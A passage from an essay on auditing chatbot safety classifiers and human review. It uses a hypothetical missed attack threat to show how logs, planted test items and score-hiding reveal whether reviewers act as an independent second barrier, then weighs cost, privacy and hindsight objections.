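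Pinterest's sampling system keeps the sampled items, their weights and labels, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy, so staff can trace a change with a database query. In the child-protection trial reported in *Better Together?* (2025), researchers encouraged workers to write down the tool's score or the words "No Score". A saved copy of the screen would be more reliable than notes, which people may forget to make. Time spent on an item needs careful interpretation, because a reviewer may leave a conversation open during a coffee break.

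### One case, three findings

Suppose a chatbot user spends several evenings planning an attack on a shopping centre. The classifier scores the conversation 0.58, below the threshold of 0.70. The user shows the conversation to a friend, who reports it to the company. The company does nothing, and a week later the user attacks. The classifier missed the threat, but an investigator has to decide whether the handling of the report was a second barrier.

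The routing log might show that software ranked the report by the same score of 0.58 and closed it unread after three days, with 9,000 others waiting. The investigator would then find only one barrier, because human review of the report depended on the classifier that had already failed. The remedy is to send reports of violence to a person whatever their score.

The log might instead show that a reviewer opened the report within two hours and spent nine minutes on it. The reviewer saw the full conversation but no score, and could suspend the account without approval. In earlier tests, the team had caught 92 of 100 planted threats sent through the same form. In this case, human review was a second barrier, and it failed because of the reviewer's judgement or the policy behind it.

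In a third version, the screen showed "0.58, low risk" and the reviewer spent 50 seconds on the report. The company had previously planted 200 threats with low scores and hidden the score for half of them. Reviewers dismissed 10 of the 100 threats without a visible score and 28 of the 100 with one. The estimated degree of dependence is therefore 20%, although with so few tests it could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The investigator would still count two barriers, but would assign the second a failure probability of 0.28 instead of 0.1 and recommend removing the score from the screen.

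Either finding of two barriers applies only to conversations that somebody reports. If users report 30% of the conversations the classifier misses, the classifier is still the only barrier for the other 70%.

### Objections

Cost is a serious objection to random sampling but a weak one to the other tests. A threshold comparison uses existing logs, and planted items at the airport's rate take up about 3% of reviewers' work. Pinterest says using a language model cut the operational cost of labelling its samples more than tenfold. But blind review tests the reviewers' own judgement, so a model can't replace them.

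Audits that add items to reviewers' queues expose them to more disturbing material. At Pinterest, the model labels content in bulk and trained staff see only what they need to validate, which reduces their exposure. Operators can also limit exposure by favouring score-hiding, which adds no items to anyone's queue, and by keeping blind reviews of the worst material small. A few hundred items can reveal strong dependence, as in the example with 200 wrong flags.

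Privacy is harder to protect, because a random sample of unflagged chats consists almost entirely of innocent people's conversations. Dobi and colleagues reply that their labellers receive content without users' identities, and that Pinterest restricts access to the data and limits how long it keeps it. That reply is more convincing for images that thousands of people have viewed than for a user's conversation about an illness, which may identify the user even without a name. A chatbot company could have software screen the sample and show people only the apparent threats, but the software may miss the same threats as the classifier.

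Hindsight can bias a repeat review of a notorious case. To limit this, the investigator can remove names and dates, mix the conversation in with ordinary ones and give the set to ten reviewers who don't know it is there. If eight of them escalate it, the original dismissal was unusual. If only two do, most of the company's reviewers would probably have dismissed it, and replacing the reviewer who did so would change little. Reviewers may still recognise a conversation that has been in the news, so the company should run this test before the text becomes public.
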